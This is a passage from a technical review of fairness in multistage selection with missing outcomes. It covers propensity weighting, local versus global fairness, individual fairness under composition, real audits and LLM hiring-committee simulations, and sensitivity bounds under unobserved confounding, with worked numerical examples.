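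The limit reduced the average gap in all nine simulations. Jia and colleagues call the loss of precision negligible, and in most cases it was. In the first COMPAS simulation, however, precision fell from 0.67 to 0.60, which erased almost half of the improvement over the past policy. In the second German simulation, the limit erased the whole improvement.

These simulations are mild tests of the fairness constraint. In seven of the nine, the policy with no limit already had an average gap below η, so the constraint mattered only in some runs. They are also mild tests of missing outcomes, because the simulated first stage rejected few promising people. Under the published formula, someone with a 30% predicted chance of a good outcome passed that stage about 90% of the time. Real firms often reject most applicants on their résumés, which produces much larger weights.

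Tang, Koçyiğit and Vayanos (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, used records of real decisions in Los Angeles to design policies for assigning scarce housing to homeless people on a waiting list. They estimate that their policies would raise the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, and that making allocations or outcomes fair by race would lower that rate very little. Each person waits for only one allocation, so the study does not test a process that rejects people at successive stages.

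### Does the propensity depend on group?

Jia and colleagues define and estimate the propensities of past decisions given X alone, but the weighting must also account for group if past selectors treated the groups differently. In their appendix, they list 12 of the Adult data's 13 features as covariates and gender separately as the protected attribute, so the propensity model apparently left gender out.

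This does no harm in the synthetic test because group affects those decisions only through the two recorded scores, and the selection probabilities have exactly the logistic form that the researchers fit. The test therefore shows how the method performs when both assumptions hold and the propensity model has the right form.

In the other tests, the second-stage decision uses group directly. Two people with identical files can differ by a factor of 11 in their odds of selection. For example, a majority member might have a 77% chance and a minority member a 23% chance. If the groups are equally large and nothing else in the files reveals group, a model without group gives both people a propensity of 50% and a weight of 2, but the correct weights are 1.3 for the majority member and 4.3 for the minority member.

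Such errors can produce a false gap between groups. Suppose each group has 100 qualified people with strong files and 100 with weak files. People with weak files had the chances just given, and the same bias gives people with strong files chances of 98.5% and 86%. A policy that selects everyone with a strong file has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, but weights that ignore group give estimates of 41% for the majority and 67% for the minority. Closing this false gap would mean selecting fewer qualified members of the minority, the same error as in the earlier lending example.

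The researchers measured the gaps in the table on test data with known outcomes, so those results are still valid. But the constraint may have used distorted estimates during training. An analyst can avoid this problem by including group membership in the propensity model, even if the selection policy never uses it.

### What the fairness limit guarantees

Jia and colleagues describe their solution as asymptotically consistent, meaning that the learned policy approaches the best linear policy as the number of records grows, provided that the assumptions hold and the propensity estimates become accurate. Consistency does not establish how fair a policy trained on 200 people will be. The paper's two proofs show that the solver's version of the problem respects the original constraints on the weighted records, but neither bounds the gap among new applicants.

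That gap can be much larger than η by chance. Suppose the weighted records are as informative as 30 qualified people in each group, and that the policy selects about half of them. The estimated gap then has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Estimating the gap to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 2,100 qualified people in each group. Searching over many policies makes the estimate less reliable, because the solver may choose a policy whose measured gap is small by luck.

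The results show this kind of variation, which matters because an employer will train and use only one policy. In the first Adult simulation, η was 0.22, and the gap averaged 0.17 over 20 policies, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A policy one standard deviation above the average would have a gap of 0.30. The same calculation gives a gap above η in five of the nine simulations, so some individual policies probably exceeded the limit even though their average was within it.

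An employer could set aside some records, use them to calculate a confidence interval for the gap, and adopt the policy only if the whole interval is below η. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops confidence sets for a related quantity, the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy, when outcomes are missing for rejected people. These confidence sets, too, are valid only asymptotically.

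### Path-specific fairness over several decisions

A causal alternative came earlier. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, learn a sequence of decisions under path-specific fairness constraints. They allow group to affect decisions and outcomes through certain permitted variables, such as prior convictions, and treat every other effect as unfair. If V is the permitted variable, the unfair effect on the outcome is the average of

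E[Y | A=a, V=v, X=x] − E[Y | A=b, V=v, X=x],

where V is distributed as it would be in group b. Each decision has a similar formula.

The method first looks for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one among those in which all these effects are zero. It changes only how group depends on the other characteristics and how the permitted variables depend on group. Then it learns the best decisions for that world.

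One way to do this is *Q-learning*, which starts with the last decision. For each possible history, the analyst estimates the expected outcome of each choice and notes the best one. The analyst then moves back one stage and compares the choices there, assuming the best choice will be made at every later stage. Another way is to try many policies from a restricted class and estimate each one's value by weighting with the product of the propensities. So Jia and colleagues' product weights have a precedent in fair learning over several decisions, but that precedent doesn't cover outcomes that are missing after a rejection.

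New people come from the real world, not the fair one, so the policy can't use their actual group or permitted variables. It has to average over the values they might have had in the fair world, or draw values at random. Oddly, this means the policy can't use a defendant's own prior convictions, even though the method treats an effect through prior convictions as fair.

The approach also requires more knowledge than Jia and colleagues' method. The analyst must know the order in which the variables affect one another, decide which paths are fair, and have correct models of group membership and the permitted variables. There must be no hidden common causes, and the records must contain outcomes after every kind of decision. Hiring records lack some of these outcomes.

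Nabi and colleagues state that the unfair effects remain zero whatever policy the decision-maker then chooses. But their proof uses average outcomes from the original data, and a new policy can change these averages. For example, if one group benefits more from selection, selecting more people widens the difference between the groups. The theorem may therefore need a further condition. For their experiments, they report the outcomes under the fair policies but not the unfair effects that remain.

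In a simulation with two decisions and 5,000 people, the average outcome under the original decisions was 4.82. Q-learning raised it to 7.22 without fairness constraints and to 6.10 with them. Searching a restricted class of policies raised it to 7.62 without the constraints and to 6.27 with them. With either method, the fair policy kept a little over half of the improvement.

The researchers also applied Q-learning to 5,278 people in the COMPAS data, with a single decision to jail or release. They assigned a value of −1 to jailing someone, +1 to releasing someone who did not reoffend, and −θ to releasing someone who did, so a higher θ means reoffending is judged to be worse. Jail is then the better choice if the chance of reoffending exceeds 2/(θ+1), which is 67% when θ is 2 and 50% when θ is 3. For θ between 2 and 3, both the fair and the unrestricted policy would have jailed fewer people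 than the 28.9% whom the researchers counted as jailed because of high scores. For θ above 3, both would have jailed more. The fair policy narrowed the racial gap for most values of θ but did not close it, partly because it allowed effects through prior convictions. The choice of θ therefore changed the results at least as much as the fairness constraint did.

### Methods since 2025

Two later papers extend counterfactual fairness to many decisions about the same person. They use reinforcement learning, which chooses each action with its later consequences in mind. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) first estimates what a person's data would have been at each step if they had belonged to another group, then gives the processed data to a standard learning algorithm. Its fairness guarantee is asymptotic. *A Distribution Mapping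 Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another way to preprocess the data. Both methods depend on these counterfactual estimates, which Jia and colleagues avoid by using equal opportunity.

Two other papers are closer to hiring. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) studies a decision-maker who selects people over several rounds, observes outcomes only for those selected, and does not know the full applicant pool in advance. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) includes the cost of evaluating each candidate, for example through an interview, and applies social constraints to the search.

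A doubly robust estimator can reduce errors from a wrong propensity model. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses one to evaluate predictions under selective labels. *CASP* (2026) uses one for recommender systems that make two choices in succession, with weights based on the product of the two propensities. CASP also calculates a "burden", which grows when the new policy relies on choices that were rare in the past. The burden is 2 if every choice the policy makes had a past probability of 0.5, and 10 if that probability was 0.1. An employer could use a similar figure to reject policies whose apparent success depends on a handful of past hires.

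Adapting the doubly robust estimator to hiring in stages would take more than replacing the weights in Jia and colleagues' program. For applicants who were never interviewed, the analyst has only a résumé and would have to predict both their job performance and how the interview would have gone, because the new policy's second decision depends on the interview.

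## Does fairness at every stage make the whole process fair?

A hiring process can pass a fairness check at every stage and still hire a smaller share of one group's qualified applicants. Suppose an employer gives two tests and hires everyone who passes both. Each of two groups has 100 qualified applicants, and each test would pass 50 of them in either group if all 100 took it. In group a, both tests measure the same skill, so the 50 people who pass one also pass the other. In group b, the results are independent, so 25 people pass both. The employer hires 50% of the qualified applicants in group a and 25% in group b, although each test by itself satisfies equal opportunity.

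### How the rates of separate stages combine

With D₁ and D₂ as the decisions at the two stages, the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the firm hires is

P(D₂=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(D₁=1 | Y=1, A=a) · P(D₂=1 | D₁=1, Y=1, A=a).

The last factor is the pass rate among qualified people who reached the second stage. It is 100% in group a and 50% in group b, so an auditor who calculates it will find the problem, but one who relies on the test vendor's pass rates, which were measured among all qualified people, will miss it. If both factors are equal across groups, their product is too, so equal opportunity at each stage, measured this way, guarantees equal opportunity overall.

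Small gaps also multiply across stages. Suppose an auditor accepts any stage at which group b's pass rate is at least 80% of group a's. Two stages that each pass 50% of qualified people in group a and 40% in group b just meet this standard. Together they pass 25% of group a and 16% of group b, a ratio of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A third such stage would lower the ratio to about 0.51.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved the product rule for policies that deliberately favour a minority. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. If the firm triples the minority's relative chance of an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires an average of 1.5 and 0.5. Tripling the minority's relative chance at the hiring stage instead gives the same expected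 hires. If the firm favours the minority for interviews but interviewers then cut the minority's relative chance of being hired to a third, the expected hires are 1.8 and 0.2, the same as with no preference at either stage. But a later stage can't always make up for an earlier one, because a firm that interviews only one or two minority applicants can't hire more than that.

The proof requires "qualified" to mean the same thing at every stage, which Bower and colleagues consider its most troublesome assumption. Suppose each group has 100 people who would do the job well. In group a, 90 of them have a good résumé, but in group b only 60 do, because fewer received advice on writing one. The recruiter interviews everyone with a good résumé, and the interviewers hire every good worker they meet. If "qualified" means having a good résumé at the first stage and being a good worker at the second,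 each stage passes 100% of the qualified people it sees in both groups. Yet the firm hires 90% of the good workers in group a and 60% in group b.

The recruiter should have measured the first stage against job performance, but selective labels make that hard, especially when a separate company does the screening and never learns who did the job well.

### Equality at every stage or only at the end

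In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) call a process *locally fair* if it meets a fairness criterion at every stage and *globally fair* if the final selection meets it. They show that local fairness is the same whether the people selected at each stage are measured as a share of those who reached that stage or of all applicants. A locally fair process is also globally fair, but a globally fair process may favour one group early and compensate later. Jia and colleagues' limit applies to the final selection, so it is a global fairness criterion.

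Requiring local fairness can reduce precision. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 people in group a and 20 in group b have strong résumés. These 80 people are qualified and nobody else is. The firm can interview 80 people and must hire 40, at equal rates from both groups. The firm removes names from the résumés so the recruiter doesn't know anyone's group, but the interviewers do.

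| Policy | Interviewed from a / b | Hired from a / b | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates at the end only, group hidden from recruiter | 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Equal rates at both stages, group hidden from recruiter | 40 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 70% |
| Equal rates at both stages, recruiter knows group | 40 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 100% |

In the second row, any preference for strong résumés would give group a more interviews, so the recruiter has to choose at random. On average, the recruiter then finds only 8 strong applicants in group b, and the firm fills the other 12 places with unqualified people. In the third row, the recruiter can pick all 20 of group b's strong applicants and 40 of group a's.

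The *price of local fairness* is the best precision under global fairness divided by the best precision under local fairness. In the example, it is 1/0.7 (about 1.43) when the recruiter can't see each applicant's group, and 1 when the recruiter can. The globally fair policy also has a drawback, because 40 people from group a are interviewed but get no job, while everyone interviewed from group b gets one.

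Emelianov and colleagues calculate the best policies with a linear program. An applicant's chance of a job is the chance of an interview times the chance of an offer after it, and products like this make the problem nonlinear. The researchers therefore work with the chance of surviving up to each stage. Let q₁(x₁) be the probability of passing the first stage and q₂(x₁,x₂) the probability of passing both. If α₁ is the largest share of applicants the firm can interview and α₂ the share it must hire, the program is to

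maximize (1/α₂) · Σ P(x₁,x₂) · r(x₁,x₂) · q₂(x₁,x₂)

subject to

Σ P(x₁) · q₁(x₁) ≤ α₁

Σ P(x₁,x₂) · q₂(x₁,x₂) = α₂

0 ≤ q₂(x₁,x₂) ≤ q₁(x₁) ≤ 1,

plus one linear equation for each fairness requirement. Dividing q₂ by q₁ gives the rule for the second stage. If someone has a 50% chance of an interview and a 20% chance of a job, the interviewers should accept such people 40% of the time.

The program needs a variable for every combination of characteristics, so the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. It also assumes that P and r are known, so it does not deal with the missing outcomes that Jia and colleagues address with weights.

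The price of local fairness can't exceed the smaller of 1/P(Y=1) and 1/α₂. For a firm that hires 30% of applicants (α₂ = 0.3), it is at most 3.33. A lottery is fair at every stage and has a precision of P(Y=1), so the best locally fair policy does at least that well. No policy can have a precision above 1, or above P(Y=1)/α₂, which it would reach by hiring every qualified applicant. Dividing these two maximums by P(Y=1) gives the limits on the price.

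The researchers measured the price on real data from the Adult, German credit and COMPAS datasets. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features and tested combinations of five. Each combination had two ordinary features for each stage and a protected attribute, which the policy could see from the first stage, from the second or never. The policy selected 30% of people at the end. In some cases the price reached 1.6, which means that local fairness lowered precision by 37.5%, not by 60% as the paper says. The best globally fair policy sometimes had a gap of up to 60 percentage points between the groups at the first stage.

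Requiring equality at each stage generally reduced precision less when the first stage could use group membership, as in the example. When it couldn't, the best globally fair policy tended to treat the groups more equally at the first stage anyway. Removing names from résumés while also requiring exactly equal interview rates is therefore likely to reduce precision considerably. In most cases the researchers could get close to equality at each stage without losing much precision, but they could not in a few cases where group membership became known only at the second stage.

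### Repairing a process without replacing its tests

In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) study an employer that cannot redesign its tests but can decide who moves on after each one. For each group and each test, the employer's policy sets one probability of advancing for people who pass and another for people who fail. The last stage is an expensive and accurate interview, so the employer wants a high share of interviewees to be qualified.

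In the simplest example, a single test passes all qualified people in group a but only 80% of those in group b. It also passes half of the unqualified people in each group. The firm can satisfy equal opportunity in two ways. It could promote everyone who passes from group b and 80% of those who pass from group a, or it could promote everyone who passes from group a and everyone from group b, whether or not they pass. If half of each group is qualified, 64% of interviewees are qualified under the first policy and 57% under the second, but under the first the firm turns away a fifth of the qualified applicants in each group.

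Both policies use group membership. If the firm may not use it, equal opportunity requires the firm to promote people who fail this test as often as people who pass it, which makes the test useless. Blum and colleagues show that when a process has several tests, a group-blind policy may also have to bypass all of them. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) shows that applying the same tests and the same rule to everyone gives unequal error rates when the tests are noisier for one group.

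Blum and colleagues prove that if the firm cares only about precision, some best policy satisfies equal opportunity at every stage, so requiring fairness at each stage does not lower the best achievable precision. Their result differs from Emelianov and colleagues' because they always let the policy use group membership and do not limit the number of people at intermediate stages. Blum and colleagues' result no longer holds if the firm also wants to find a large share of the qualified applicants.

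Requiring fairness over the whole process also makes the best policy harder to compute, because an average of two fair policies may be unfair. Suppose two policies both promote 100% of group a's qualified members at the first stage and 50% at the second. One policy promotes group b's qualified members at the same rates, and the other promotes 50% of them and then 100%. Both policies are fair, since 50% of each group's qualified members pass both stages. Averaging the policies promotes 75% of group b's qualified members at each stage, so about 56% pass both, while group a stays at 50%. Blum and colleagues offer an exact algorithm, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of stages and groups, and a faster approximate one.

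Their model assumes that a person's chance of passing a test depends only on group and qualification, not on earlier test results. That assumption is false for group a in the example at the start of this section. An analyst who entered pass rates of 50% for both tests and both groups would predict that 25% of qualified applicants in each group pass both tests, and would find no unfairness to correct.

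### Fairness between individuals

*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups. It requires that two people's chances of selection differ by no more than d(u,v), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the purpose at hand:

|P(select u) − P(select v)| ≤ d(u,v).

If d is 0.1, a firm may give one applicant a 60% chance and the other 70%, but not 80%. Somebody has to supply d, and people may disagree about it.

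*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that decisions can violate this standard together even when each one meets it. Suppose two applicants, separated by a distance of d=0.1, apply to the same five employers. Each employer decides independently and gives the first applicant a 10% chance of an offer and the second a 20% chance. Their chances of at least one offer are then 41% and 67%, a gap of 26 points when d allows only 10.

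Unfairness can also arise before anyone applies. For example, an employer might try to show a job advertisement half the time to each of two equally qualified people. A grocery company outbids the employer for the first person's attention 80% of the time and for the second's 20% of the time, because their shopping habits differ. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second sees it 40% of the time. Each advertiser treats similar people similarly for its own purpose, and the employer has no record of people who never saw the advertisement.

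Group criteria have the same difficulty. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of the other group has a 50% chance and half has a 100% chance. Both groups average 75% for one decision. If people apply twice and need at least one acceptance, 94% of the uniform group and 88% of the mixed group succeed. If they need both acceptances, as in a two-stage process, 56% of the uniform group and 63% of the mixed group succeed. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system, so testing components separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

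Selecting a team adds another problem, because what happens to a person later may depend on who else was selected. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, prove that two individually fair stages can then be arbitrarily unfair when combined. Suppose a firm divides its applicants into teams, hires one team at random, and later promotes everyone it hired if they are team A and nobody otherwise. Every applicant has the same chance of being hired, and the firm treats all members of the hired team alike. But if hired, an applicant on team A is certain to be promoted, while an equally good applicant on another team has no chance.

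A well-meaning employer can cause similar harm. It might always put minority employees on teams with a more experienced majority colleague who can mentor them. If it later promotes the best performer on each team, the minority employees will seldom be chosen. An audit of hiring compares people's chances of joining a team, and an audit of promotion compares members of the same team. Both audits miss the harm because neither compares similar people on different teams.

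Even an audit of the whole process may miss unfairness at one stage. Suppose Alice and Bob are similar enough that their chances should differ by at most 10 percentage points (d=0.1). Each has a 10% chance of being hired, but once hired, Alice has a 90% chance of promotion and Bob has a 10% chance. Their overall chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, which is within the limit. If both are hired, however, their chances differ by 80 points. Dwork and colleagues suggest comparing chances after hiring when promotion comes much later, and overall chances when the stages follow closely and only the final result matters.

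Their remedy is to give similar applicants similar chances of being selected and of joining each type of team. The people selecting the team need to know how much later scores may vary between teams, but not the exact scoring rule. If replacing one team member with a similar person changes later treatment only slightly, the firm can assign similar applicants similar probabilities and shortlist each applicant independently with that probability. It then draws the team at random from the shortlist, starting again if the shortlist is too small. The firm can later change its bonus or promotion policy within the stated limits. If promotions depend strongly on small differences between teams, there may be no fair way to select the teams.

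### Balanced shortlists at technology firms

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends that auditors check where in the process a disparity enters, for example whether résumé-reading software loses more information from some document styles or languages than from others. Recent studies have followed applicants through several stages of hiring, using data ranging from real records to simulated committees.

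*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) models hiring when a screening algorithm must shortlist equal numbers of men and women. If fewer women apply, the algorithm has to set a lower bar for them. When the hiring manager's judgements are unrelated to the algorithm's scores, women make up half of the hires. When the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, the manager rejects the women admitted by the lower bar, and the balanced shortlist has no effect on the share of women hired. The manager in this model applies the same standard to everyone, so a fall in women's share after the shortlist does not prove that the manager is biased.

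The researchers had records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict who passed the résumé screen and another to predict whom managers advanced after the first interview, weighting the second to account for selection at the first stage. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43. They then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of women and men for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

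| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service | 38% | 50% | 47% |

Equal shortlists therefore achieved about half of the intended increase. These results come from a simulation, and managers at real firms might respond to the policy by changing their standards. The manager model used only résumés and job descriptions, and it predicted decisions much less well than the screening model. Managers also learn things at interviews that aren't on résumés, so their real judgements may be less correlated with the screening scores than the manager model's predictions are. In that case the policy would work better than it did in the simulation.

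Parasurama and Ipeirotis also propose a shortlist that has equal numbers of men and women and minimizes the difference between the scores the manager is likely to give the two groups. Of the seven methods tested in further simulations, this one produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. The records contained no data on job performance, so the researchers simulated the quality of each hire.

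### Barcelona's public employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a real hiring process. Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's employment agency, matches job seekers with vacancies through a commercial platform, TalentClue. An employer submits a vacancy, an analyst takes it on and chooses search terms, the platform searches its profiles and returns a list, the analyst selects a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. The audit covered these seven stages and about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

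Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less equal. The last column shows the women's rate divided by the men's, and the audit treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact.

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
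| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An audit that compared only the people entering and leaving the process would have found nothing wrong. These ratios could also suggest unfairness where there is none, because they compare all candidates rather than equally qualified ones. The data contained no skills or work experience, and 24% of entries lacked the candidate's gender. The audit therefore can't show how much of each gap came from the candidates' backgrounds, the platform's search or the analysts' choices. One person can also appear in many pairings, so treating each pairing as independent may make the results look more certain than they are.

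Missing outcome data is a more basic obstacle. Employers did not systematically report what happened after they received a shortlist, so even the total number of hires is uncertain. The agency also did not record which profiles the platform had left out of its results. Without knowing who would have performed well, nobody can calculate equal opportunity at any of the seven stages.

People over 55 were absent from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. In either case, a comparison of pass rates can't detect unfairness to people who never enter the process.

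### Hiring committees made of language models

Some developers now build hiring systems from several language models that play different roles. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system in simulation. One committee of models, playing a technical lead, a developer and a recruiter, screened each candidate. A second committee, playing three executives, decided on those who passed. The researchers changed one detail at a time in real, anonymized résumés, such as a name, a university or a gap in employment, and kept skills and experience the same. They ran the system with three models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and collected 311,494 records.

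Differences in hiring rates between groups of candidates were mostly small, but there were larger differences in the steps before the decision. With OpenAI's model, written assessments flagged signs of a career gap for 94% of candidates who had one and 32% of those who did not. Candidates from top-tier universities were only one or two percentage points more likely to get the job than those from the lowest tier, but they scored higher with all three models.

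The difference in flags overstates the unequal treatment, because assessors can mention a career gap only when a candidate has one. Candidates with gaps also drew more requests for sceptical follow-up checks, which is better evidence of a burden, but the requests were part of the simulation and nobody carried out the checks. The assessments were also answers to the researchers' questions, which may have shaped them.

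Zhao and colleagues then gave the models specific instructions, for example to cite job-related evidence before treating a career gap as a risk. These instructions lowered the overall index of unequal treatment by 72%, while a general reminder to avoid bias raised it by 17%. The specific instructions changed the hiring rate only from 92.5% to 90.7%. A system that hires more than nine in ten candidates leaves little room for differences in who gets the job. An employer that hires one in fifty could see much larger gaps with the same scores, because small differences in score would decide many more cases.

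## What can be known when past decision-makers used unrecorded information?

Weighting and outcome models both assume that the records contain everything that influenced past selection and also predicts the outcome. Interviewers and judges often know things that aren't in the records. When they act on this information, the records are no longer enough to determine how many of the people they rejected were qualified, or what share of qualified people a new policy would select. An analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the records. This range narrows if the analyst assumes a limit on how much rejected people differ from selected people with the same records.

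### An impression nobody wrote down

Suppose 100 job applicants have identical résumés. Managers interview each applicant and form an impression they don't write down. Of the 50 applicants who make a good impression, 40 would perform well, as would 20 of the 50 who make a poor impression. The managers hire 40 of the applicants who make a good impression and 10 of those who make a poor one.

On average, 36 of these 50 hires perform well, or 72%. The files are identical, so everyone has a propensity of 0.5 and each hire counts twice. The weighted records therefore contain 72 qualified applicants, although there were only 60. A model of job performance fitted to the hires gives every applicant a 72% chance of performing well. The doubly robust estimator also gives 72%, because both of its models leave out the impression.

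With 100,000 such applicants, the estimate would still be 72%, with a smaller margin of error. More records reduce chance variation but not the error caused by how the managers chose. To remove that error, the firm would need other data, such as notes of the managers' impressions or the performance of people it hired without regard to those impressions.

A defendant's demeanour in court can have the same effect. If defendants who seem reliable are more likely to be released and also more likely to return for trial, weighting overstates how many detained defendants would have returned. If demeanour sways the judge but is unrelated to what defendants do later, weighting still works.

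### False gaps and hidden gaps

The error can differ between groups. Suppose loan officers know group a's neighbourhood well and can often tell from a conversation which applicants will repay. They know little about group b, so their choices in that group are effectively random. Each group has 100 applicants with high credit scores, all of whom get loans and 80 of whom repay. Each also has 100 low scorers, and the officers approve 50 of them. A new policy would select only the high scorers. To estimate its true positive rate, the analyst counts each approved low scorer twice.

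| | Low scorers who would repay, a / b | Repaid among the 50 approved, a / b | Estimated TPR, a / b | True TPR, a / b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | 40 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 57% / 67% | 67% / 67% |
| Hidden gap | 20 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 67% / 67% | 80% / 67% |

In the top row, the policy treats the groups equally but seems to favour group b. A lender that adjusted the policy to remove this apparent advantage might refuse qualified members of group b. In the bottom row, the policy favours group a by 13 percentage points, but the two groups have identical records, so no calculation on those records could reveal the difference.

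### Worst-case bounds

A lender approves 60% of applicants, and 90% of them repay. Approved applicants who repay therefore make up 54% of all applicants. Nobody knows what the refused 40% would have done. If none of them would have repaid, the overall repayment rate is 54%, and if all of them would have, it is 94%. In general,

P(Y=1) = P(S=1)·P(Y=1 | S=1) + P(S=0)·P(Y=1 | S=0).

The records supply everything except the last factor, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The range is therefore as wide as the share of applicants the lender refused, no matter how many applications it has on file.

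Now assume that refused applicants would repay at between half the approved applicants' rate and the full rate, or between 45% and 90%. The overall repayment rate then lies between 54% + 0.4·45% = 72% and 54% + 0.4·90% = 90%.

It matters whether the limit applies to default or repayment. Assuming that refused applicants are at most twice as likely to default as approved applicants is far stronger here than assuming that they are at least half as likely to repay. Approved applicants default 10% of the time, so under the first assumption refused applicants would default at most 20% of the time, and the overall repayment rate would be at least 86%. The second assumption allows refused applicants a default rate of up to 55%, more than five times that of approved applicants.

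### Bounds on a gap in true positive rates

The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity. For one group, let q₁ be the number of people known to be qualified whom the new policy selects, and q₀ the number it rejects. Let u₁ and u₀ be the unknown numbers of qualified people among past refusals whom it would select and reject. Then

TPR = (q₁ + u₁) / (q₁ + u₁ + q₀ + u₀).

The rate is highest when u₁ is as large as possible and u₀ as small as possible, and lowest in the opposite case.

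In the hidden-gap example, q₁ is 80 and q₀ is 20 in both groups. The officers refused no high scorers, so u₁ is zero, but u₀ could be anything from 0 to 50. The true positive rate is therefore between 80/150 = 53% and 80/100 = 80% in each group, so the gap between the groups could be as large as 27 points in either direction.

If we assume that refused low scorers would repay at a rate between 20% and 40% (half to all of the rate for approved low scorers), u₀ is between 10 and 20. The true positive rate is then between 67% and 73%, and the gap is at most 6 points. This range excludes the true gap of 13 points because the assumption is false for group a, where the officers had approved every low scorer who would repay.

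These limits on the gap combine the highest possible rate for one group with the lowest possible rate for the other. Assuming that refused applicants differ from approved ones to the same degree in both groups would give a narrower range. In this example, the gap would be exactly zero, because that assumption rules out the officers being better at judging one group than the other.

### A general method

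Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop these bounds for files with many characteristics. They build on work that the economist Charles Manski began in the late 1980s. Their method starts from the *confounding function*,

δ(x) = P(Y=1 | S=0, X=x) − P(Y=1 | S=1, X=x),

which is the difference in success rates between rejected and selected people with the same file. If e(x) is the propensity and r₁(x) the success rate among selected people, the probability that someone with file x is qualified is

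r(x) = r₁(x) + (1−e(x))·δ(x).

The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both to zero assumes no unrecorded confounder, and setting them as far apart as probabilities allow gives the worst-case bounds.

One way to set the limits is to assume, as above, that rejected people's rate is between Γ₁ and Γ₂ times that of selected people with the same file. Another is to use a *proxy outcome*, which is available for everyone. For example, a mortgage lender may know whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card. The analyst assumes that card and mortgage outcomes would agree as often among refused applicants as among approved ones. If they agree 90% of the time and 30% of refused applicants defaulted on a card, between 20% and 40% would have defaulted on the mortgage. With the earlier 60% approval rate, overall repayment would be between 78% and 86%. Limits can also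 come from random variation in who decided each case, as when cases are randomly assigned to judges.

Many statisticians instead use the *marginal sensitivity model*, which limits how strongly unrecorded information affected selection. Among people with the same file, the odds of selection for those with a given outcome may differ from the average odds by at most a factor of Λ. If the propensity is 50% and Λ is 2, a qualified person's chance of selection can be from 33% to 67%. Rambachan and colleagues show that this model implies ratio limits on the outcome. They find it easier to reason about outcomes than about what influenced past decisions, which may involve several people. A loan, for instance, requires both the bank's approval and the applicant's acceptance.

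The method bounds precision, calibration, average squared error, true and false positive rates, and the differences between groups in all of these. To estimate the bounds, the analyst randomly divides the records into parts and fits models of e(x) and r₁(x) on one of them. On another part, the analyst uses the known outcomes to correct each person's estimated bound, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a prediction, and then fits a model that predicts the corrected bound from the file. To bound a true positive rate, the analyst uses a linear program on a third part to find the permitted missing outcomes that make the rate as high or as low as possible.

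The correction makes the bounds less sensitive to errors in the two models. In a simulation with 5,000 people and 500 characteristics, the method's average squared error was 1.9% higher than that of an ideal version that knew e(x) and r₁(x). Without both the correction and splitting the records, the error was 18.4% higher than the ideal version's. A better estimator makes the bounds more accurate but doesn't narrow the range between them.

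### Personal loans in Australia

The 2024 version of Rambachan and colleagues' paper applies the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that applicants who got no loan would have been between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as borrowers with the same file.

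The lower limit is debatable because some of these applicants had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for better terms from a competitor. People with better offers may well be safer than the bank's borrowers.

With Γ=2, the researchers built a cautious credit score from the highest default risk that the assumption allows and compared it with an ordinary score trained only on borrowers. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

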